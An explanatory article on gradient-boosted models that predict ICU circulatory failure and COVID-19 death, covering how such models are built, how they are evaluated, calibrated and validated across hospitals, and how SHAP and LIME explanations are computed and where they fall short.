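# Machine-learning prediction of circulatory failure and COVID-19 death: explanations and tests in other hospitals

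## Gradient-boosted prediction in hospitals and how it is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses facts such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease or to suffer some event later. Doctors have used simple versions for decades, often as point scores on a card. More recently, researchers have turned to machine learning, and one of the most common methods is gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Two gradient-boosted models attracted wide attention in 2020. A Swiss group predicted circulatory failure in intensive care patients in Bern, and a Chinese group used three blood tests to predict death from COVID-19 in Wuhan. Both groups presented their models as interpretable and tested them on patients outside the training data.

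### What an intensive care unit records

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Bedside monitors continuously record heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, nurses enter observations and drug doses, and the laboratory reports blood results a few times a day. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) used data from more than 54,000 admissions to the Bern ICU, with nearly 5,000 variables and over three billion recorded values.

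Two of these variables, mean arterial pressure (MAP) and lactate, matter most here. MAP is the average pressure in the arteries over a whole heartbeat. It drives blood through the organs, and doctors start to worry when it stays near or below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Cells release more lactate when they have to break down sugar without enough oxygen. A healthy person at rest usually has less than 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/l) of blood. Neither measurement is conclusive alone, because some people have low blood pressure without harm, and lactate also rises with liver disease and certain drugs. Low pressure and high lactate together suggest that the circulation is no longer bringing the tissues enough oxygen. The Bern group therefore defined circulatory failure as lactate of at least 2 mmol/l together with either a MAP of at most 65 mmHg or treatment with drugs that support the circulation.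 The definition includes these drugs because they can keep a patient's pressure normal while the underlying problem continues.

Monitors record blood pressure automatically, but measuring lactate requires a blood sample, which staff tend to take when they suspect a problem. The number of lactate tests is therefore informative whatever the results. Researchers call this measurement intensity, and a model can learn from it as readily as from the patient's physiology.

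Bedside devices usually sound an alarm when a single measurement crosses a fixed limit. Many of these alarms need no action, and staff who hear them all day begin to respond late or not at all, a problem called alarm fatigue. Hyland and colleagues note that it ranked seventh on a list of the top ten technology hazards from the ECRI Institute, an American patient-safety organisation. A model that combines many variables might raise fewer and better alarms. It might also worsen alarm fatigue, because a program that updates its score every five minutes produces 288 scores per patient per day, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

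When beds ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to decide quickly who could go home, who needed a ward and who needed intensive care, a process called triage. A single estimate of a patient's risk of death, made at admission, might help with triage, although it is of little use for guiding treatment hour by hour in intensive care. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 and note that hospitals routinely use very few of the prediction models published in any field.

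### Building a model one tree at a time

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether lactate is above 4 mmol/l and whether the patient is over 70. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a number. Every patient who reaches the same leaf gets the same number, so a single small tree gives only a handful of different predictions. Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001) set out in general form in *Greedy Function Approximation*, adds together many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

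In an invented example, 10 of 100 patients die. The simplest starting point is to give everyone a risk of 10%. The residual is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted risk, so it is +0.9 for each patient who died and −0.1 for each survivor. Of the 20 patients with lactate above 4 mmol/l, 8 died, compared with 2 of the other 80. The residuals add up to +6 in the high-lactate group and −6 in the low-lactate group. A first tree that splits the patients at this lactate value will therefore raise the predicted risk for the high-lactate group and lower it for the rest.

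The corrections are added to the log-odds, not to the risk. The odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds can take any value, so adding corrections never produces a risk below 0% or above 100%. The program multiplies each tree's correction by a learning rate, often 0.1 or less, before adding it. With a rate of 0.1 and a commonly used penalty (explained below), the first tree moves the predicted risk from 10% to about 12% for the high-lactate patients and to about 9% for the others. The observed rates were 40% and 2.5%, so most of the error remains. The program then computes new residuals and fits a second tree to them, which may split on lactate again or on another variable, such as age. It repeats these steps for hundreds of rounds.

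Taking smaller steps, by lowering the learning rate, improves predictions. In a simulation with 5,000 training cases, Friedman compared several learning rates and scored each model by its average error relative to the best constant guess. With full-size steps, the error reached its minimum of 0.48 after 15 trees and then grew because later trees were overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the training data. At a rate of 0.125, the lowest error was 0.32, after 146 trees. A rate of 0.03 took 855 trees and brought no further improvement. Friedman could not fully explain why smaller steps helped.

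How does the program choose the question in each tree? XGBoost, a widely used implementation that Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, introduced, scores every candidate split by how much it would reduce the error:

$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{\text{left}} + S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{all}}) - \gamma, \qquad \text{where } S = \frac{G^2}{\lambda + H}$$

S reflects how much a single leaf could reduce the error for a group of patients. The program calculates S for the patients who would go left, for those who would go right, and for both groups together. G is the sum, over the group, of the slope (first derivative) of the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. For a yes-or-no outcome with the usual logistic loss, each patient's slope is the predicted risk p minus the outcome, which is the residual with its sign reversed. H is the sum of the second derivatives, which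 measure how quickly the slope changes and here equal p(1 − p) for each patient. After the split, each leaf receives the score −G/(H + λ). The constant λ (lambda) shrinks these scores, most strongly in leaves with few patients, and γ (gamma) is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf.

In the invented example, G is −6 and H is 1.8 for the high-lactate group, while G is +6 and H is 7.2 for the others. With λ set to 1, the gain is half of (36/2.8 + 36/8.2), or about 8.6, minus γ. The term for all patients together is zero because residuals of opposite sign cancel out within a group. The gain is therefore large when a question separates patients whose risk the model underestimates from patients whose risk it overestimates. A split is worth adding only if the gain before subtracting γ is larger than γ, as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains.

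LightGBM, the implementation that the Bern group used, works on the same principle and differs mainly in speed. The exact method in XGBoost sorts the patients by each variable and tries every possible cut. LightGBM first groups the values into a limited number of bins and tries only the borders between bins, an option that XGBoost also has. *LightGBM* (Ke, Meng and colleagues, 2017) introduced two more ways to reduce computation. The program keeps all the cases with large errors but only a weighted random sample of those with small errors, and it merges columns that are almost never non-zero at the same time. On public datasets, training ran up to about 20 times faster with almost the same accuracy. Speed mattered to Hyland and colleagues, who had 15 million labelled time points, but they chose LightGBM because it performed best overall among several methods, including deep learning.

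The two programs can also grow differently shaped trees. Many tree programs complete one level of questions before starting the next, but LightGBM always splits the leaf that would reduce error the most, so one branch may become much deeper than the rest. According to LightGBM's *Features* page, this can cause overfitting when data are few, but users can limit the depth. A hospital with several hundred patients has more reason to do so than one with several million time points.

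Boosted trees suit hospital tables partly because a tree uses only the order of the values in a column. It makes no difference that one column is in mmHg and another in years, or that a few readings are extreme. XGBoost and LightGBM also handle missing values by default, so no one has to estimate a lactate result for a patient who never had the test. When XGBoost builds a split, it tries sending all patients with a missing value to the left and then to the right, and keeps the direction that reduces the error more.

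If doctors at one hospital order lactate only for patients who look ill, a model that accepts blank cells will learn that a missing result means low risk. That rule will give misleading predictions at a hospital that tests everyone on arrival or rarely tests at all. Filling the gaps with estimates beforehand, as the Bern group did, does not remove the problem if the model also receives the number or timing of tests as a feature.

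### Measures of ranking and of alarms

A boosted model outputs a score for each patient or each moment. Turning scores into alarms requires a threshold, and every threshold produces some mixture of correct and false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates 32 performance measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX marked 578 women as high risk, and 414 of those had cancer.

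Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of events that the model catches, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 414 of 578, or 72%. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the event who set off an alarm, here 164 of 460, or 36%. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is a poor guide when events are rare, because if 3% of patients deteriorate, a program that never raises an alarm is 97% accurate.

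All of these figures change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. Medical papers often call the AUROC the c-statistic. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model with serious faults can still have a high AUROC. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery, but the AUROC would still be 0.91.

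The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is calculated in the same way, from a plot of precision against recall. Many researchers prefer it for rare events, and Hyland and colleagues called it more informative for them. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on medical AI, takes the same position. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute it in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They proved that, apart from a fixed effect of prevalence, the two areas differ only in how they weight false positives. AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of all cases that score above it, so false positives near the top of the ranking count for more. The rarity of an event does not by itself make either weighting better.

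Where false alarms are a serious burden, as in a busy ICU, there is a case for using AUPRC, which emphasises the top of the ranking. Where a missed case does more harm, that emphasis is misplaced. McDermott and colleagues also found that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair to groups with lower prevalence. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, it favoured the higher-prevalence group, and in the more realistic version of the test it made the ranking worse for the other group. Their results on real data were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and clearer where prevalence differed. AUPRC is also harder to compare between hospitals, because a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 everywhere but an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which varies between hospitals.

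### Why precision falls where events are rarer

Precision depends on prevalence, even if the model separates sick from stable patients equally well in both places. Circulatory failure followed within eight hours at 3.1% of time points in the Bern data and 1.8% in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Boston. A hypothetical score with 90% recall and 30% precision at the Bern prevalence would have a precision of only about 20% at the MIMIC-III prevalence, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate.

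| | 3.1% positive | 1.8% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive time points | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Caught, at 90% recall | 2,790 | 1,620 |
| Negative time points | 96,900 | 98,200 |
| False alarms, at a false-positive rate of about 6.7% | 6,510 | about 6,600 |
| Precision | 30% | about 20% |

The second hospital would have about as many false alarms as the first, because nearly all time points are negative in both places, but two fifths fewer events to catch. Its staff would answer about five alarms for each correct one, compared with a little over three in the first hospital, even though the AUROC could be identical. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Bern, where Hyland and colleagues computed precision and recall from alarms and episodes of failure instead of single time points. They also assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same between hospitals, which they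 often do not when the patients differ in other ways. The example shows why a precision figure means little without the prevalence, and why the Bern group adjusted the Boston data to the Bern prevalence before comparing the two.

### Calibration, recalibration and net benefit

Ranking patients by risk is enough to decide which of two to see first, but a doctor deciding whether a 10% risk justifies an operation needs the 10% to be accurate. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event. The best check is a plot of observed frequency against predicted risk, on which a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. The curve for ADNEX lay almost entirely above the diagonal, and there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted, despite its AUROC of 0.91.

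Statisticians often summarise the plot with two numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. An intercept above 0 means that the predicted risks are too low overall, and one below 0 means that they are too high. The slope describes the spread of the risks. A slope below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low, which is a typical sign of overfitting. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its risks were too low on average, but their spread was about right.

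The same two numbers offer a repair. In logistic recalibration, a hospital uses its own patients to estimate a new intercept a and slope b, and then replaces each predicted risk p with a corrected one:

$$\text{log-odds}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b \times \text{log-odds}(p_{\text{old}})$$

Changing a moves all the predicted risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. If b is 1 and a is −1, a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 8%. Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer patients than training a new model. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. A model that relies on the wrong signals for a new hospital will still rely on them after recalibration, although its predicted risks will be closer to the observed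 rates.

When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX in this way, its plot moved closer to the diagonal, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. Raising risks that had been too low pushed more women over the threshold, which caught more cancers but also produced more false positives. Accuracy gives missed cancers and false positives equal weight, which few doctors would do.

Net benefit takes the difference in harm into account. Someone who operates at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so the threshold implies how to weigh the two. Net benefit is the number of true positives per patient minus the number of false positives per patient, with the false positives multiplied by the odds of the threshold, here 1 to 9. For ADNEX that gives 414/894 minus one ninth of 164/894, or 0.44. This figure is meaningful only when compared with simple policies.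 Giving no one the advanced operation has a net benefit of 0, while giving it to all 894 women has a net benefit of 0.43. At this threshold, the model's advantage over operating on everyone was therefore equivalent to only a little over one extra cancer, net of harms, per 100 women. The margin differs at other thresholds, so researchers usually plot net benefit over the whole range that doctors consider reasonable. AUROC can't provide this comparison because it doesn't account for how harmful each kind of mistake is.

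### Internal, temporal and external validation

A model nearly always appears to perform well on the patients it was trained on. Collins and colleagues tested this with data from a trial in injured patients. They repeatedly fitted a model of death within 28 days to samples of different sizes. Ten of the model's predictors were pure noise. Its true AUROC was about 0.815. In small samples, the AUROC measured on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 and was much too high on average.

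Internal validation corrects for this by testing the model on held-out patients from the same source. The simplest method sets some patients aside at random. Cross-validation rotates the held-out group so that each patient is tested once. Collins and colleagues prefer cross-validation or the related bootstrap because neither permanently removes patients from the training data. These methods can detect overfitting, but not faults that the training and test patients share. Such faults include label leakage, where the training data include information that would not exist at the moment of prediction, and reliance on local habits. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays whose apparent skill came in large part from how the hospital handled its patients. Its AUROC was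 0.78 in a random test set. This fell to 0.67 after researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex and similar traits, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched on scanner type and the priority of the order.

Temporal validation tests the model on later patients from the same hospital. It can show whether performance fades as treatments, patients and record-keeping change. For example, EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across about 317,000 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC showed no steady decline. COVID-19 models were exposed to faster change, from new variants, better treatment and vaccination. Later patients share a laboratory, staff and software with the training group, so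 good temporal results are weak evidence that a model will work in another hospital. Some researchers count temporal validation as a form of external validation, which can make a study's test seem more demanding than it was.

External validation, in the stricter sense, applies the unchanged model to patients from another hospital, region or health system. If researchers retrain the model on the new hospital's data, they learn whether the method works there, but not whether the original model does. An external test can expose differences in case mix and in how staff take measurements and treat patients.

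In a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for the greater similarity among the new patients removed about a third of that drop. Patients who resemble one another are harder to rank, so a model's AUROC can fall in a new hospital even if the relationships it learned still hold. A very mixed group of patients can also inflate its AUROC.

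A single external test also covers few of the places where a model might be used. Researchers tested one COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but the expected ratio of observed to predicted deaths in a new group ranged from 0.23 to 1.89. Depending on the group, the model might predict anywhere from more than four times as many deaths as occurred to only about half as many. Van Calster and colleagues report that calibration usually worsens more than ranking when a model is used in a new place, and they conclude that no model is ever permanently validated.

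*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test the model on its own past records, then run it silently alongside normal care, and repeat the checks for as long as the model is in use. The argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how care is delivered, such as which tests staff order and when, because these may not mean the same thing at every hospital. The disagreement is partly about terms, since the first local test is also an external validation, done at the hospital where the result matters for deciding whether to use the model. Studies at other hospitals still help anyone deciding whether a model is worth trying at all.

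Even perfect predictions on old data don't show whether patients fare better with a model than without it. Hospitals can learn this only by studying the model in use. Once staff act on a warning, they may prevent the event, which makes a correct prediction look like a false alarm.

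## How explanations of boosted models are computed

The Bern and Wuhan groups both called their models interpretable, but they meant different things by the word. The Wuhan model is a single decision tree that uses three blood tests, and a doctor can apply it by hand. The Bern system adds up the outputs of far more trees than anyone could follow, so its developers calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation because it is calculated separately, after the model is trained.

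### The dispute over readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, instead of trying to explain models they can't. For tables of meaningful features, she saw little difference in accuracy between boosted trees and simple rule lists once someone had prepared the data properly. She therefore rejected many researchers' assumption that a readable model must predict less well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from using the results to find and fix faults in the data. She also reported that, on data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences had a similar error rate to COMPAS, a commercial score that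 American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors.

Rudin also objected that a post hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation may also reproduce the model's predictions but calculate them differently. For example, age and criminal record correlate with race in American data, so an explanation could cite a person's race although the model never received race as an input. She suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an unreadable model where a readable one performs equally well. She conceded that readable models take more work, partly because finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem.

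Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations may not replicate what the model computes, but argue that they can still give doctors a working understanding of the model, make doctor and model more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions that rely on it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) objects that developers often leave the aim of an explanation vague, although different people need different explanations, and that the focus on explanation has led them to neglect justification. The last objection seems right for numerical explanations, since knowing that lactate raised a score doesn't tell a doctor whether the score is a good reason to act. Experiments with clinicians are needed to test whether explanations make doctors more accurate.

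Simple models can also mislead. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant features, so its coefficients were easy to read but misdescribed the data. Boosted trees also predicted better than linear models on all three of their medical datasets. These results don't fully address Rudin's argument, because she recommends short rule lists and point scores built from features that analysts refine as they go, rather than a linear model fitted once to a fixed table. A hospital can find out which approach works better on its own data only by building a good readable model and comparing it with the boosted one.

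### Importance from splits

The simplest way to describe a boosted model is to find which features its trees use most. A program can count the splits on each feature or add up the gain (the reduction in error described earlier) from those splits. Both totals describe the whole model, so they can't explain the prediction for one patient, and they can be misleading even about the whole model.

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed this with two small trees that score patients on fever and cough. The first tree gives a score of 80 to patients with both signs and 0 to everyone else. The second adds 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more. This change moves cough to the top of the tree, and if the four combinations of signs are equally common, cough's share of the total gain falls from 67% to 44%. The last question in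 each tree removes most of the error, so whichever feature comes last gets most of the gain.

Permutation importance avoids this fault. The program shuffles one feature's values among the test patients and measures how much the model's error grows. Like the other two measures, it gives each feature a single score for the whole model.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains single predictions and works with any kind of model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it, mainly with examples from text and images. To explain how a model classified a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words removed and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a few words and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original document. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation,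 and they describe how the classifier behaves close to this document.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program was right for 94% of held-out posts, but the explanations included words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the program's accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

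One weakness is that a new set of random copies can give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The user must also choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and no theory determines the right choice.

### Shapley values

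*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which replaces that choice with a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for this patient and a base value, the prediction the model would make without knowing any of the features.

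Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk of circulatory failure for a patient with neither high lactate nor low blood pressure, 10% with high lactate only, 6% with low blood pressure only, and 30% with both. For a patient with both signs, the explanation must divide the rise of 28 percentage points between lactate and blood pressure. How much lactate adds depends on whether it is considered before or after blood pressure, so the Shapley value averages over both orders.

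| Order | Lactate adds | Pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Pressure first | 30 − 6 = 24 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |

Lactate receives 16 points and pressure 12, which add up to 28. For any number of features M, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

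Here N is the set of all features, S is any subset that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, there are two possible subsets S, and the fraction is one half for each.

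Lundberg and Lee justified the formula by three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the contributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, its credit does not fall. They showed that only Shapley values have all three properties among explanations that add up one number per feature. Gain violates consistency in the fever and cough example, whereas the SHAP value of cough for a patient with both signs rises from 30 to 35. LIME also adds up feature effects, but its usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

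A single number per feature doesn't show how features act together. In the lactate example, high lactate alone adds 8 points and low pressure alone adds 4. The remaining 16 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits them equally between the two features. A doctor who sees "lactate +16, pressure +12" can't tell whether the features interact or their separate effects add up to the same total. SHAP interaction values, an extension for pairs of features, would report the 16 shared points separately.

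### The algorithm for trees

The formula needs the model's output for every subset of features. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so direct calculation is impossible and general-purpose methods use random samples of them. Tree-based models allow a shortcut, which Lundberg and colleagues called Tree SHAP.

To estimate the output when some features are unknown, the program walks down the tree. At a question about a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At a question about an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it. If 30% of training patients went left, the left branch counts for 30% of the average. Repeating this walk for every subset of features would still take too long, so Tree SHAP handles all subsets in one pass. On the way down, it tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each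 branch, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on subset size. At each leaf, it calculates how much the leaf's value contributes to the Shapley value of each feature on the path.

The time needed to calculate Shapley values directly grows in proportion to TL2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. With Tree SHAP it grows in proportion to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Tree SHAP explains each tree separately and adds up the results, which is valid because the Shapley values for a sum of trees equal the sums of the Shapley values for each tree.

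The trees in a boosted classifier add up to log-odds, so Tree SHAP's contributions are naturally in log-odds. The choice of scale affects the explanation. On the log-odds scale, lactate in the example receives 1.80 and pressure 1.25, and the interaction makes up only 7% of the total rise, compared with 57% on the risk scale. If the output is an alarm that goes off when risk exceeds 8%, lactate gets all the credit, because high lactate triggers the alarm with or without low pressure. If the threshold is 20%, only the two signs together trigger the alarm, and they share the credit equally. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found such disagreements in logit and probit models, including over which feature mattered most and whether its effect was positive or negative. They concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

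### Compared with whom?

The contributions depend on the reference group, even when the patient, the model and the predicted risk of 30% stay the same. The worked example compared the patient with someone who had neither sign. If the comparison is instead with a patient who has low pressure but normal lactate, the risk rises from 6% to 30%, and lactate receives all 24 percentage points because the two patients do not differ in pressure. If the reference group contains equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the contributions are the averages from the two comparisons, 20 points for lactate and 6 for pressure.

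SHAP values therefore depend on the group used for comparison. A hospital with many patients in shock and a general ward could get different explanations for identical patients. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference that could avoid this, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can change the explanation fundamentally. Zero is especially unsuitable for blood pressure. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has decided what "without this feature" means, and that different decisions give very different results.

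### Correlated features

The method used to fill in an unknown feature matters most when features are correlated, as lactate and blood pressure are in very ill patients. Two methods are common. Marginal Shapley values take the missing value from the whole reference group, ignoring what is known about the patient, while conditional Shapley values take it only from patients who resemble this one in the known features.

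In a hypothetical hospital, half of the patients have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and the other half have neither. A model that uses only lactate predicts a risk of 10% if lactate is high and 2% if it is normal, so its average prediction is 6%. For a patient with both signs, the marginal method attributes all 4 percentage points of the rise from 6% to 10% to lactate. The conditional method attributes 2 points to each feature, because lactate can be inferred from blood pressure.

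*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still ranked body mass index as important because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional method also gave credit to the seven unused features in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available. They also showed that if the program requires exact matches and every value in the data is unique, all features receive equal credit, because any one value is enough to identify the patient.

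The marginal method never credits a feature the model doesn't use, but it runs the model on combinations of values that may not exist in any patient, such as a minimum blood pressure higher than the average. Chen and colleagues see the disagreement between marginal and conditional values as part of the general problem of correlated features, not as a defect specific to Shapley values. They recommend marginal values for studying what a model computes and conditional values for studying what information it depends on, including information it receives indirectly through a correlated feature.

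Tree SHAP has a conditional and a marginal version. The walk described above only roughly approximates the conditional method, because it always gives zero to a feature that no tree uses. Interventional Tree SHAP calculates marginal values exactly for a chosen set of reference patients. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without naming the version and the reference group has not fully described its method.

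### Impossibility results

Correlation between features also causes a problem earlier, during training. If two features carry nearly the same information, a boosted model may rely mostly on one of them, and retraining with a different random seed may make it rely on the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can agree with every retrained model, stay the same across those models and order every pair all at once. They checked the four-line proof in the proof-checking language Lean. It assumes only that some of the models rank the first feature higher and others the second, so any fixed order must contradict some of them.

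In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of correlated features flipped 48% of the time, which is close to chance. The paper's formula for the size of the imbalance in boosted trees is less secure because it rests on idealised assumptions. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the favoured feature will have 5.3 times the importance of its partner. In the paper's XGBoost simulations, the ratio of split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and report ties between features that the average can't separate.

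For a hospital that uses one fixed model, the explanation is correct despite this instability, since that model happens to use one feature and not its twin. The instability is a bigger problem for papers that present a SHAP ranking as a list of the most important risk factors for a disease, because a different seed might have produced a different list.

A feature's SHAP value can differ from how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. In the worked example, pressure received 12 points, but changing it to normal would lower the predicted risk from 30% to 10%, a drop of 20 points. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature can have a positive contribution even when raising it would not raise the prediction, and a contribution of zero even when the model uses it. In a model with a single feature, for example,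 the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, which does not show whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases from that point.

Their theorem covers every method, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the prediction minus the base value and which treats each feature on its own in a model without interactions. No test that uses only these contributions can be guaranteed to do better than guessing at how the model behaves near a given patient. The theorem assumes that the features are continuous, that the reference group extends beyond the patient's immediate neighbourhood, and that the possible models include a wide range of functions made of straight-line pieces. It is a worst-case result, because the guarantee would have to hold for every model in that range.

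Neural networks, which the experiments used, meet the assumption about model type. Boosted trees do not strictly meet it, because their output changes in steps. Across tabular and image datasets, SHAP was close to guessing at deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but gradients are no use for a tree, because its output is flat between steps. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the new prediction. This does work for trees, and a hospital can do it thousands of times a second.

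The explanation describes the model, not the patient. If someone types in a normal blood pressure, the predicted risk falls to 10%. If a doctor raises the pressure with drugs, the patient's real risk may fall by more, by less or not at all, because the drugs may not treat the cause of the low pressure. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe marginal Shapley values as interventions on the numbers entered into the computer.

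### Correct explanations of wrong predictions

A SHAP value is calculated with the Shapley formula from the model, the patient's features and a reference group, without using the patient's outcome. It is therefore the same whether the patient later deteriorates or goes home, and no set of SHAP values can show that a model's predictions are wrong.

A hypothetical model uses only the number of recent lactate tests. In the hospital that supplied the training data, staff test a fifth of patients frequently, and 20% of those patients deteriorate, compared with 4% of the rest. The model learns these risks, and its average prediction is 7.2%. For a frequently tested patient, SHAP correctly attributes 12.8 percentage points to the number of tests. In a second hospital, frequent testing is routine for all patients, and 7% of them deteriorate. The model predicts 20% for every patient there, almost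 three times the actual rate.

With the first hospital as the reference, the number of tests again contributes 12.8 points to the prediction for each of these patients. With the second hospital as the reference, it contributes zero because all the patients have the same value, and the whole error is included in the base value of 20%. Both explanations are faithful to the model, so the error can be detected only by comparing the predictions with what happened to the patients.

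Explanations can still make readers suspicious of a model. The word "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism, and Rudin thought that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed a neural network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. A problem with lactate is harder to spot because doctors expect it to matter and may not notice that the model responds to how often staff test for it. A readable model makes such a feature easier to find, but the reader still has to know how the next hospital works.

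Some developers have treated explanations as evidence of reliability. *Prognostic Assessment of COVID-19 in the Intensive Care Unit* (2020) describes an XGBoost model that predicts death, based on 123 patients from one Wuhan hospital. The developers explained the model with SHAP and LIME, and expected the explanations to greatly increase users' trust. On a test set of 25 patients from the same hospital, the model had an AUROC of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.00). The explanations came from the same model and the same patients, so they added nothing to that evidence.

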